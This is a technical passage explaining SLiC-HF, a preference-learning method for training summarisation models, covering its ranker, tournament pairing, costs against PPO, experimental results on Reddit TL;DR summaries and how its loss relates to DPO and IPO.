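The samples need to differ from one another but still make sense. Zhao and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which means raising each token's probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescaling. A token that was twice as probable as another becomes 2.7 times as probable. They also restricted each choice to the 40 most probable tokens.

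With about 117,000 training posts and seven pairs per post, the sampled version has roughly 820,000 pairs, nearly 13 times as many as the direct version. But the extra pairs contain no new human judgements. If the ranker has a systematic bias, such as ranking long summaries too highly, it affects all the pairs, so adding more does not average it out.

### From samples to pairs

Zhao and colleagues trained two kinds of model to judge the samples. Both were based on the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a pretrained model that takes in text and produces text.

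The pointwise reward model takes a post and one summary and outputs "Good" or "Bad". To train it, Zhao and colleagues split each human comparison into two examples, labelling the preferred summary "Good" and the rejected one "Bad". A summary's score is the probability the model assigns to "Good". They scored all eight sampled summaries for a post, then drew eight pairs and treated the higher-scoring summary in each pair as the preferred one.

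Splitting the comparisons loses information. A decent summary gets the label "Good" if it was compared with a poor one and "Bad" if it was compared with an excellent one, but the reward model's input doesn't include the other summary. OpenAI's reward model also scores one summary at a time, but it largely avoids this problem because its training loss depends on the difference between the two summaries' scores.

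The pairwise ranking model, which outputs "A" or "B", also supplies the automatic win rates. Its training examples include preferred summaries in both positions so that it does not learn to favour one. The reward model matched human labels on 71.3% of held-out comparisons, about two percentage points below the ranking model. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to noise from turning comparisons into separate scores. Their reward model was trained on "Good" and "Bad" labels, so the result does not show that a ranker would also beat a reward model like OpenAI's.

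A ranker that only compares summaries gives no scores to sort by, so Zhao and colleagues ran a knockout tournament. With four candidates, the ranker first compares c₁ with c₂ and c₃ with c₄, then compares the winners. Suppose c₁ and c₄ win their first matches and c₄ wins the final. The tournament has then produced three training pairs:

- c₁ preferred to c₂
- c₄ preferred to c₃
- c₄ preferred to c₁

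Each match eliminates one candidate until one remains, so m candidates take m − 1 matches and yield m − 1 pairs. Eight candidates give 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 pairs. Comparing every candidate with every other would take 28 calls to the ranker.

The knockout format also prevents contradictory pairs. A ranker might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of likelihoods could satisfy the margin for all three pairs. In a knockout, a candidate drops out after its first loss, so the pairs for a post can never form a cycle like this.

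Stronger candidates appear in more of the tournament's pairs. With eight candidates, the winner appears in three of the seven pairs, always as the preferred summary, while the four that lose in the first round appear once each. Liu and colleagues describe this as a bias towards summaries that the ranker scores highly. They compared a full tournament with its first round alone, which gives m/2 pairs, using DPO's logistic loss instead of the hinge loss. The table gives win rates against the summaries in the Reddit TL;DR dataset, judged separately by the ranker that had labelled the pairs and by PaLM 2-L, a general-purpose language model prompted with examples.

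| Samples per post | Pairs used | Win rate, ranker | Win rate, prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | First round only | 88.6% | 68.5% |
| 8 | Full tournament | 90.7% | 68.6% |
| 64 | First round only | 88.9% | 68.8% |
| 64 | Full tournament | 91.1% | 71.1% |

With eight samples, as in SLiC-HF, the later rounds improve only the scores from the ranker that supplied the labels. With 64, the full tournament also scores better with the independent judge. Some of that gain may come from the extra data, since a tournament supplies nearly twice as many pairs as its first round.

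### The target summary, and why no frozen copy is needed

Zhao and colleagues tried two targets for the supervised term: the dataset's own summary, written by the Reddit poster, and the best-ranked of the eight samples. The choice made little difference to their results, which is useful because the best-ranked sample is available even for posts that nobody has summarised. That sample is also the preferred summary in three of the seven pairs, so for those pairs the supervised term and the hinge both raise the likelihood of the same summary.

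Later papers often write the loss with the preferred summary of the current pair as the target instead. Examples are *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) and *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). While the hinge is active, the preferred summary's gradient has a weight of 1 + λ and the rejected summary's has a weight of 1. Once the hinge is inactive, these weights fall to λ and 0. This target resembles the best-ranked one when the pairs are sampled, but with direct pairs it trains the model to imitate whichever model or person wrote the preferred summary. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) still combines a raw hinge with a supervised term on the preferred output, and adds a penalty that keeps the tokens of rejected outputs from becoming too improbable.

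A KL penalty needs the SFT model's probabilities, which usually means keeping a frozen copy of that model in memory. Cross-entropy needs only the probabilities that the model in training gives to the target's tokens. The two methods had worked about equally well in 2022, so Zhao and colleagues could drop the frozen copy without expecting much worse results.

A short derivation explains why cross-entropy can do a similar job. *Preference Goal Tuning* (2024), which applies preference losses to game-playing agents, includes it in an appendix. If the targets y are random samples from the SFT model, the average cross-entropy is

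E[−log P(y | x)] = KL(P_SFT ‖ P) + H(P_SFT)

H(P_SFT) is the entropy of the SFT model, a measure of how varied its outputs are. It does not depend on the model being trained, so reducing the cross-entropy reduces the KL divergence by the same amount.

For example, suppose only two summaries are possible. The SFT model gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the model being trained gives each 0.5. The cross-entropy is 0.69, of which 0.56 is entropy and 0.13 is KL divergence. If training restored the original probabilities, the divergence would be zero and the cross-entropy would reach its minimum of 0.56.

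Neither of SLiC-HF's targets fits the assumption exactly. One is a human-written summary from the dataset, and the other is selected as the best of eight samples. The supervised term therefore pulls the model towards human summaries or the SFT model's better samples, and only approximately towards the SFT model itself.

The divergence also runs in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF, which averages over summaries written by the model in training. Suppose that model moves half its probability to a nonsensical text with a log-likelihood of −100 under the SFT model, which halves the probability of every other summary. The cross-entropy on the SFT model's samples rises by only 0.69, the effect of that halving. The KL divergence used in RLHF rises from 0 to about 49. Cross-entropy therefore helps keep the SFT model's summaries probable, but does much less to stop the model from adding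 bad new ones.

Liu and colleagues found that the supervised term hardly mattered when they trained on sampled pairs. They varied its weight from 0 to 500, and the win rate according to the prompted judge stayed between 67.3% and 67.8%. With a weight of 0, the hinge evidently worked well on its own, at least in their setting. The result at 500 is puzzling because, under the formula, so large a weight should overwhelm the hinge. Their implementation may scale the two terms differently.

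### Cost compared with PPO

Zhao and colleagues compared the resources needed for SLiC-HF with those needed for OpenAI's PPO training. In the table, p is the number of parameters in the summarisation model.

| | PPO | SLiC-HF, sampled-and-ranked pairs | SLiC-HF, direct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional models | Reward, value, SFT | Ranker | None |
| Parameters in memory during training | 4p | p | p |
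| Parameters updated at each step | 2p | p | p |
| Summaries sampled | 1 million | 800,000 | None |
| Sampling and scoring in parallel | Within a batch | Across the whole training set | Not needed |

Stiennon and colleagues stored the weights for reinforcement learning as 32-bit numbers, so one set for their 6.7-billion-parameter model takes about 27 GB of memory and four sets take 107 GB. SLiC-HF needs only one set because the ranking is finished before this stage of training begins.

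The saving in total memory is smaller than four to one. The Adam optimiser, which Stiennon and colleagues used, stores two running averages for every parameter it updates, and each of those parameters also needs a gradient. PPO updates two of its four models, so it holds about ten numbers for each parameter of the summarisation model. SLiC-HF with the same optimiser would hold four, a saving of 60% before counting the memory for intermediate calculations.

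Sampling in advance also saves time. At OpenAI's batch size of 256 for the larger model, PPO needs about 3,900 rounds to generate a million summaries, and each round must wait for the previous round's weight updates. All of SLiC-HF's samples come from the same fixed SFT model, so any number of machines can generate them in parallel. T5 can also process each post once and reuse the result for all eight summaries, which helps because the posts are much longer than the summaries.

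SLiC-HF also avoids PPO's value network, which makes predictions from unfinished summaries. PPO uses these predictions to work out which tokens helped. OpenAI used a separate value network, as large as the summarisation model, because sharing weights between the two risked damaging the summarisation model early in training. Zhao and colleagues argue that the predictions are likely to be noisy, because even people find it hard to judge a summary from its first few words. They conjecture that SLiC-HF trains more stably without a value network, but they did not test this separately. Afanasyev and Iov describe a later reinforcement learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), that also needs no value network. It samples several outputs for a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

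The ranker is one of two parts of the sampled version of SLiC-HF that still need a lot of computing resources. It has 11 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as the 770-million-parameter summarisation model used in most of the experiments, and Zhao and colleagues report that smaller T5 rankers did not train reliably. Four copies of the summarisation model would have only 3.1 billion parameters in total, so training the ranker is likely to be the most memory-intensive part of the process. The advantage of using one set of weights instead of four therefore applies only to the final stage.

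Generating and ranking the samples also takes compute. The table's figure of 800,000 summaries may be too low, since eight summaries for each of the 123,169 posts that Zhao and colleagues mention would be about 985,000, almost as many as for PPO. The ranker then makes seven comparisons per post, generating only one token for each. Zhao and colleagues give no running times, but Liu and colleagues report that sampling and ranking took less than 10% of total training time in a more demanding procedure, with 64 samples and about 67 comparisons per post.

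## SLiC-HF against fine-tuning and PPO on Reddit summaries

Zhao and colleagues tested SLiC-HF on the Reddit TL;DR data, with the 770-million-parameter T5-Large as the summariser and the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL as the ranker. They trained every variant from the same SFT model. None of OpenAI's human comparisons included a summary written by T5, so the experiments also test whether feedback collected for one family of models can improve another.

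Each model summarised about 6,000 validation posts using beam search with four candidates. The table gives the ranker's win rates for these summaries against the reference texts, which are the posters' own summaries.

| Training | Average words | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Ranker win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference texts | 27.1 | – | – | 50% |
| SFT model | 23.6 | 35.1 | 26.8 | 44.96% |
| Further fine-tuning on human-preferred summaries | 31.2 | 33.0 | 24.6 | 51.65% |
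| Further fine-tuning on best of eight samples, chosen by reward model | 27.7 | 35.3 | 26.2 | 63.24% |
| Further fine-tuning on best of eight samples, chosen by ranker | 28.3 | 35.4 | 26.6 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, direct pairs | 41.0 | 33.8 | 24.7 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF, sampled pairs, reward model | 38.4 | 33.9 | 24.8 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF, sampled pairs, ranker | 38.0 | 34.5 | 25.4 | 86.21% |

All the SLiC-HF rows use the posters' summaries as the target of the supervised term. Using the best-ranked samples instead gave win rates of 83.52% for the reward model and 85.51% for the ranker. With 6,000 posts, sampling error alone is about half a percentage point for each figure, so these differences mean little.

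The comparison with further fine-tuning shows how much the rejected summaries contribute. Fine-tuning on only the preferred summaries from the human comparisons gave a win rate of 51.65%, while SLiC-HF used both summaries in each comparison and reached 82.92%. When the summaries were sampled from T5 and chosen by the ranker, fine-tuning reached 65.43% and SLiC-HF 86.21%. A preferred summary may still be poor, because it only has to be better than the alternative. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate it anyway, whereas the hinge loss trains the model to make it more likely than the rejected summary.

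Win rates were two to four points higher when the ranker labelled the pairs than when the reward model did. Zhao and colleagues link this to the ranker's better agreement with human labels. But the ranker also judged the summaries, which favours a summariser trained on its choices, so these win rates alone cannot show which labeller is better.

ROUGE fell slightly, as Zhao and colleagues had expected. With ranker-labelled pairs, ROUGE-1 dropped by 0.6 points and ROUGE-L by 1.5. The SFT model scored higher than every version of SLiC-HF on both measures but had the lowest win rate in the table.

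### A larger summariser and more samples

Zhao and colleagues also tried SLiC-HF with an 11-billion-parameter summariser, and separately increased the number of samples per post from 8 to 64.

| Summariser | Training | Samples per post | Average words | Ranker win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million | SFT | – | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| 770 million | SLiC-HF | 8 | 38.0 | 86.21% |
| 770 million | SLiC-HF | 64 | 40.5 | 86.41% |
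| 11 billion | SFT | – | 24.1 | 62.34% |
| 11 billion | SLiC-HF | 8 | 36.9 | 96.10% |

Making the SFT model 14 times as large added 17 points, while applying SLiC-HF to the small model added 41. The two gains combined well. After SLiC-HF, the larger model scored higher than the smaller one with slightly shorter summaries, so extra length does not explain its higher score.

However, Zhao and colleagues did not report human ratings for the larger summariser. It and the ranker also started from the same pretrained T5-XXL, so they may share weaknesses. The 96.10% result is strong evidence that its summaries score well with this ranker, but weaker evidence of how readers would rate them.

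Sampling 64 summaries instead of 8 added only 0.2 points. The ranker's scores may not have reflected a real improvement at this level. In the full-tournament tests by Liu and colleagues, the same increase in samples raised the win rate measured by the prompted judge but barely changed the one measured by the ranker.

### Why the summaries grew longer

SLiC-HF summaries averaged 38 to 41 words, compared with about 24 for the SFT model and 27 for the reference texts. Summary length stabilised during training with sampled pairs. With direct pairs, the calibration loss fell as it should, but the summaries kept getting longer throughout training.

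Zhao and colleagues therefore used the ranker to choose a checkpoint from the direct run, one with only a moderate increase in length. This weakens the case for direct pairs, because their main attraction is that they need no ranker, yet the researchers needed one to decide when to stop. The 82.92% win rate is also biased upward, because it was measured with the same ranker used to select the checkpoint that scored highest.

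The human comparisons contain only a small preference for length. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that preferred summaries in the TL;DR data averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2. Yet models trained on these pairs with DPO wrote summaries about twice as long. To find out why, they used each trained model to score summaries by how much training had raised their probability. These scores had little relation to length on the human comparisons, but length explained 30% to 46% of their variation on the models' own new outputs.

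This result fits Zhao and colleagues' suspicion that the problem comes from a mismatch between other models' summaries and the trained model's own. A fixed set of pairs contains no examples of the longer summaries the model starts to write, so nothing in the data corrects the increase in length. But Park and colleagues did not test SLiC.

The raw hinge loss may itself favour longer summaries, beyond any preference for length in the labels. The SFT model usually gives the shorter of two summaries the higher likelihood, so pairs in which people preferred the shorter one are more likely to meet the margin already and add nothing to the loss. The loss would then come disproportionately from pairs in which people preferred the longer summary, even if the labels favour length only slightly overall.

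Other preference losses also need early stopping. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models on the TL;DR pairs with DPO, IPO and a normalised hinge loss. When the settings let the models move far from the reference model, most runs peaked about a quarter of the way through the data and then got worse.

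### Do people agree with the ranker?

SLiC-HF's high win rates could partly reflect over-optimisation, which OpenAI had seen with its early reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reproduced the rise and fall in quality in a controlled setting, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges.

Using validation posts does not prevent this. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an overfitted model has memorised its training examples, whereas an over-optimised model has become better at getting high scores. It can therefore get high scores on new posts too, without writing better summaries.

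To check the ranker's results, Zhao and colleagues hired crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each of 100 validation posts, three workers saw four unlabelled summaries in random order. They scored each summary from 1 to 5, marked whether it was factual and chose the best. The fine-tuned model in this test was trained on the best of eight samples, while SLiC-HF was trained on pairs labelled by the ranker, with the best-ranked sample as its target.

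| | Reference text | SFT model | Further fine-tuning | SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best | 13% | 5% | 5% | 73% |
| Average quality | 3.17 | 3.10 | 3.32 | 3.82 |
| Judged factual | 94.16% | 94.85% | 94.85% | 96.56% |

Raters had no majority preference for the remaining 4% of posts. Their average quality scores put the four systems in the same order as the ranker did. Among the 86 posts where they chose either SLiC-HF or the reference text, they chose SLiC-HF 85% of the time, close to the ranker's 85.5%. Raters could also choose two other summaries, so this is not quite a head-to-head result, but it gives no sign that the ranker greatly overstated SLiC-HF's advantage.

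The ranker's scores were less informative about further fine-tuning. The ranker put the further fine-tuned model 20 points above the SFT model, but raters chose each as best equally often and scored them only 0.22 apart. The factual results are weak evidence about any of the systems, because with about 300 judgements per system, SLiC-HF's lead over the SFT model comes to about five judgements.

SLiC-HF's summaries in this test were much longer than the others, so Zhao and colleagues also grouped summaries by their length relative to the reference text and compared average quality within each group. SLiC-HF's summaries were still better on average than those from the SFT model and from further fine-tuning. Length may explain part of SLiC-HF's advantage over fine-tuning, but apparently not all of it.

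### The comparison with PPO

Zhao and colleagues asked raters to compare SLiC-HF's summaries with those OpenAI had released from its 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model, rather than training a PPO model themselves. They also compared their own SFT model with OpenAI's to see whether either method had a better starting point.

| T5-Large model | OpenAI model | Average words (T5 / OpenAI) | Win rate (T5 / OpenAI) | Quality (T5 / OpenAI) |
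|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 23.7 / 24.6 | 56% / 44% | 3.59 / 3.48 |
| SLiC-HF, ranker | PPO | 36.9 / 33.0 | 66% / 34% | 3.85 / 3.61 |
| SLiC-HF, reward model | PPO | 38.4 / 33.0 | 56% / 44% | 3.78 / 3.70 |

Only the difference in the middle row is statistically significant. Once Zhao and colleagues controlled for length, SLiC-HF and PPO performed about equally well. They conclude that SLiC-HF is a competitive alternative to PPO and at least as good in their human evaluation.

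This conclusion rests on human judgements, so using the ranker as both labeller and judge does not directly undermine it. The high automatic win rates do not support it, however, because Zhao and colleagues report no ranker score for the PPO summaries.

The 56% to 44% result is very uncertain. If this comparison used 100 posts, like the four-way test, the 95% confidence interval for SLiC-HF's win rate would run from about 46% to 66%, which includes both a small loss to PPO and a two-to-one win. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the methods are equal.

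T5's SFT model already led OpenAI's by 56% to 44%, the same margin by which SLiC-HF with the reward model later beat PPO. SLiC-HF and PPO may therefore have improved their SFT models by similar amounts, with T5 keeping its small initial lead. The quality scores are consistent with this, rising by 0.19 from SFT to SLiC-HF with the reward model and by 0.22 from SFT to PPO. But raters gave PPO's summaries an average of 3.61 in one comparison and 3.70 in the other, so differences of less than 0.1 are hard to interpret.

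T5-Large, with 770 million parameters, had already matched a model almost nine times its size after SFT, before any preference training, so that match is not an achievement of SLiC-HF.

#### Length and the 48-token limit

SLiC-HF's summaries were 12% longer than PPO's when it used the ranker and 16% longer when it used the reward model. Length cannot explain why the ranker version did better against PPO than the reward-model version did, because the ranker version's summaries were shorter. Length could still explain much of the ranker version's lead over PPO, so the length-controlled result matters more than the 66% win rate.

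Results with PPO suggest that such length effects can be large. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length accounted for about a third of their 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model's advantage over supervised training. Singhal (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF in three other settings.

The two systems also worked under different length rules. Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) checked OpenAI's original PPO checkpoint in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* and found that its summaries always stayed within that limit. Zhao and colleagues mention no limit for SLiC-HF. At roughly 1.25 tokens per word, its average summary would be 46 to 48 tokens long, so many summaries probably exceeded 48. If raters liked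 the extra detail, the limit put PPO at a disadvantage.

#### A larger ranker

SLiC-HF's ranker had 11 billion parameters, while the reward model behind PPO had 6.7 billion. This probably gave SLiC-HF only a small advantage. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling a reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. At that rate, the larger ranker would gain about 1.3 points. Zhao and colleagues also describe their ranker and reward model as similar in accuracy to OpenAI's.

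The ranker's direct comparison of the two summaries may matter more. SLiC-HF's win rate against PPO was ten percentage points higher with the ranker than with the reward model, although the two versions were compared with PPO in separate tests. Zhao and colleagues present the use of pairwise comparisons as an advantage of SLiC-HF, which needs only a judgement of which summary is better, while reinforcement learning needs a score for each one.

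PPO could also use such a ranker. Liu and colleagues show how to turn its comparisons into scores by comparing every summary with the same baseline summary. If the ranker prefers a summary to the baseline with probability p, the score is log(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 75% gives a score of 1.1, and 50% gives 0. Zhao and colleagues did not test PPO with such scores, so their results do not separate the benefit of a better labeller from that of SLiC's loss.

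#### What a new PPO run might have shown

A fairer test would be to train the same T5 model with SLiC-HF and with PPO, using the same labels, length limit and way of generating summaries. Zhao and colleagues chose not to do this because PPO is hard to implement and tune correctly.

Later work supports the claim that PPO is difficult to get right. When Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's pipeline, they documented more than 20 implementation details that could affect the results. Two of their 1-billion-parameter runs drifted so far from the SFT model that they produced summaries with words run together. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred these models' summaries to the reference summaries less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best 6.9-billion-parameter model. The quality of a PPO baseline therefore depends heavily on the particular run.

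Some indirect evidence also suggests that a new PPO run could have been harder to beat. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) tested DPO and HyPO, a variant of DPO with an added KL penalty, on the TL;DR data. HyPO beat DPO but had a lower win rate than one published for PPO in a similar setup. The PPO result again came from another group's study, and SLiC was not tested.

SLiC-HF also benefited from PPO through its training data. According to counts from Stiennon and colleagues, about 23% of the human comparisons include at least one summary from an earlier PPO model. OpenAI's final PPO model had the same benefit, since its reward model was trained on the same comparisons. But SLiC-HF avoided reinforcement learning only in its own training. A group that had never run PPO would need comparisons of summaries from other models, and these experiments do not show how well SLiC-HF would work with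 such data.

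## How SLiC differs from DPO and IPO

Zhao and colleagues released SLiC-HF in May 2023, the same month DPO appeared. Both methods train on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. SLiC-HF's hinge loss comes from the 2022 experiments, while DPO's loss is derived algebraically from the objective that RLHF maximises, which is why it includes a reference model. IPO's loss is derived from a modified version of that objective.

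### From the RLHF objective to DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same trade-off as PPO training, between a high reward and a small KL divergence from the reference model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(P ‖ P_ref)

The average is over outputs y that the model P writes for the input x. A larger β makes it more costly to move away from the reference model P_ref. The best possible P has an exact formula:

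P*(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this formula into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(P ‖ P*). The first term does not depend on P, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when P equals P*.

For example, suppose only two summaries are possible. The reference model gives them probabilities of 25% and 75%, and the less probable one has a reward one point higher. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies its odds by e² (about 7.4), which raises its probability to 71%. With β = 5, its probability rises only to 29%.

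The formula is no use for training as it stands, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. But it also gives the reward in terms of the optimal model:

r(x, y) = β log [P*(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both summaries have the same input, so they have the same Z(x), and it cancels. This leaves

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(βρ)

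ρ = log [P*(y⁺ | x) / P_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log [P*(y⁻ | x) / P_ref(y⁻ | x)]

The quantity ρ is the log-ratio difference. It equals the preferred summary's lead under the trained model minus its lead under the reference model. DPO puts the model being trained in place of P* and adjusts it to make the observed labels as probable as possible:

L_DPO = −log σ(βρ) = log(1 + e^(−βρ))

DPO therefore fits a reward model and a language model with the same weights. Rafailov and colleagues show that this restricts the possible rewards very little. Under mild assumptions, any reward function can be put in this form by adding a term that depends only on the input, and adding that term changes neither the preferences nor the best model.

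DPO's gradient weights each pair by β × σ(−βρ). The weight is large when the implied rewards put the pair in the wrong order and shrinks as the order improves. In experiments without this weighting, the language model could degenerate. SLiC's hinge loss also lacks the weighting, but its gradient is zero once the pair is separated by the margin.

### IPO and near-certain preferences

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, found a weakness in this approach. If everyone prefers one summary to another, the Bradley-Terry model can match that unanimous preference, a probability of 100%, only if the difference in reward is infinite. The formula for P* then gives the losing summary a probability of zero, however large β is, because a finite penalty cannot offset an infinite difference in reward.

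Small samples create the same problem even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer a summary, three raters will all choose it about half the time. In a dataset with only one label per pair, every preference looks certain.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF is less prone to this because its reward model never fits the labels perfectly. It gives finite scores where a perfect fit would need infinite ones. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

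IPO replaces the reward with a probability, which cannot exceed one. It maximises the probability that people prefer the model's output to one from a fixed source, such as the models that wrote the training pairs, minus a KL penalty with weight τ. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the same reason for using IPO, which is that DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can outweigh the KL term.

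The objectives behind DPO and IPO differ in how much they reward an increase in p, the probability that a response wins a comparison. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of winning, log(p / (1 − p)). Raising p from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. IPO maximises p itself, so the same changes add 0.1 and 0.009 to its objective.

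The resulting loss is

L_IPO = (ρ − 1/(2τ))²

IPO pulls the log-ratio difference towards a fixed target, 1/(2τ), from above or below. The factor of 2 comes from using each pair twice, with a target of 1/τ in the original order and 0 in reverse. The average squared error is smallest halfway between these two targets.

The simplest test has two possible outputs, one always preferred to the other, and a reference model that gives each 50%. DPO moves all the probability to the preferred output for any β. IPO gives it 99% with τ = 0.1, 62% with τ = 1 and 52% with τ = 5, so τ controls how far the model moves from the reference.

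Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small models with three possible outputs. The data contained one comparison of each pair: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. DPO learned to always choose A, whatever the regularisation strength τ, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference model as τ increased. In a related test, one output never won a comparison, and DPO reduced its probability to zero. The researchers expect this second problem to be more common in real data, because most possible outputs appear rarely or only once.

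The models in these examples had a separate adjustable number for each output. A language model uses the same weights for all its outputs, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can limit each other's effect. Training also usually stops long before the loss reaches its minimum. The examples show that DPO's loss can always be lowered further when all the labels for a pair agree, but not how much this harms a summarisation model.

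### The normalised hinge loss

SLiC had no comparable derivation. In their work on rejection sampling, Liu and colleagues supplied one by treating preference training as classification. A classifier receives two summaries and computes a score to predict which one people preferred. A positive score means it predicts that people preferred y⁺.

DPO is logistic regression with βρ as the score. It converts the score to a probability with σ and maximises the probability of the observed labels. SLiC's calibration loss instead applies a hinge loss to the score, as a support vector machine (SVM) does, and its score is the preferred summary's lead.

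Liu and colleagues describe SLiC as "almost" an SVM. Their own hinge experiments omit two parts of SLiC-HF, the supervised term and the knockout tournament. A more important difference from DPO is that SLiC's score does not involve a reference model. Replacing the lead with the log-ratio difference gives the normalised hinge loss:

L = max(0, 1 − γρ)

Liu and colleagues propose applying the hinge loss to βρ, both as an improved SLiC and as the SVM counterpart of DPO. Here ρ is the policy's lead (the log-probability of the preferred summary minus that of the other) minus the same difference under the reference model. Under DPO's derivation, βρ is a difference in reward, so this loss has a closer link to RLHF than the raw hinge loss does. The raw loss uses the lead alone, which is a difference in reward only if the reference model gives both summaries the same probability.

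Many later papers call the normalised hinge loss "SLiC". For example, *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) credits the original method to Zhao and colleagues and the normalisation to Liu and colleagues, then uses "the SLiC loss" for the normalised formula. Tianqi Liu and Rishabh Joshi co-wrote both this paper and SLiC-HF, so the new usage is not just a misreading by outsiders.

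This usage is not universal. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) uses the name SLiC for the original formula, with δ, a supervised term and no reference model. A result labelled "SLiC" may therefore come from the raw hinge loss, with or without a supervised term, or from the normalised hinge loss, so the formula is a more reliable way to identify the loss than the name or the citation.

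### The same pair under four losses

The pair from the earlier worked example shows how much the choice matters. The SFT model is also the reference model, so ρ starts at 0. The table uses δ = 1 for the raw hinge loss, γ = 1 for the normalised hinge loss, β = 1 for DPO's logistic loss and a target of 1 for IPO's squared loss.

| log P(preferred) | log P(rejected) | Lead | ρ | Raw hinge | Normalised hinge | Logistic | Squared |
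|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −42 | −40 | −2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| −41.5 | −40.5 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| −40.5 | −41 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.08 | 2.25 |
| −40 | −41.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 6.25 |

When the preferred summary has a log-probability of −40.5 and the other has −41, the raw hinge loss still pushes them apart at full strength, because the preferred summary leads by only 0.5. The normalised hinge loss has no effect, because the log-ratio difference of 2.5 is already past the margin. The logistic loss keeps pushing the summaries apart, but at about 8% of the raw hinge loss's strength. The squared loss pushes them back together, because 2.5 is above the target.

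In the second row, the normalised hinge loss and the squared loss are zero, but the model still gives the rejected summary the higher likelihood. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves a general version of this for IPO. If the reference model gives the rejected output a log-likelihood more than 1/(2τ) higher than the preferred one, a model with zero loss still ranks the pair incorrectly. The same is true of a model that stops exactly at the margin of the normalised hinge loss. With the raw hinge loss, any pair with zero loss is ranked correctly.

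Now suppose the SFT model already ranks a pair correctly, with log-likelihoods of −40 for the preferred summary and −42 for the rejected one. The raw hinge loss is 0 from the start. The normalised hinge loss is 1, as for the previous pair, and training will increase the preferred summary's lead from 2 to 3.

A raw margin of δ is equivalent to a normalised margin of δ minus the reference model's lead. That normalised margin is 3 for the first pair and −1 for the second. The raw hinge loss therefore concentrates on pairs that the SFT model ranks badly, while the normalised loss initially gives every pair the same push.

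Each approach has an argument in its favour. If a good summary starts with a log-likelihood 5 points lower than the other summary's simply because it is longer, training with the raw hinge loss has to close the whole gap. Subtracting the reference model's log-likelihoods removes that requirement and, at least at the start of training, the possible bias towards pairs in which people preferred the longer summary.

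However, the 2022 method was designed to make a summary's likelihood indicate its quality. Beam search uses the trained model's own likelihoods, without subtracting those of a reference model. A loss that stops adjusting a pair while the worse summary is still more likely therefore leaves that pair ranked wrongly by likelihood.

### What happens when raters disagree

The losses also differ when raters disagree. Suppose many raters label the same pair and the model can set ρ freely for that pair. The table shows the value of ρ that minimises the average loss, using the same settings as before.

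| Raters who prefer y⁺ | Logistic (DPO) | Normalised hinge | Squared (IPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 100% | no limit | 1 or more | 1 |

DPO adjusts ρ until σ(ρ) equals the share of raters who prefer y⁺. IPO's solution for ρ also depends on the size of the majority but never exceeds the target. The hinge loss moves ρ to the same value for a narrow majority as for a large one, so ρ reflects which summary most raters prefer but not how many prefer it. The raw hinge loss has the same effect on the lead.

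This loss of information matters less when a ranker supplies the labels, as in the sampled version of SLiC-HF. The ranker gives each pair a single label, so the bottom row, where DPO has no limit, applies to every pair, including those on which people would be almost evenly split.

### One family of losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write the three losses that use a reference model in a single form:

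L = f(βρ)

The loss f(z) is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for DPO, (z − 1)² for IPO, and max(0, 1 − z) for the normalised hinge loss, also called SLiC. f must slope downwards at z = 0 so that training starts by raising the preferred output's probability relative to the rejected one's.

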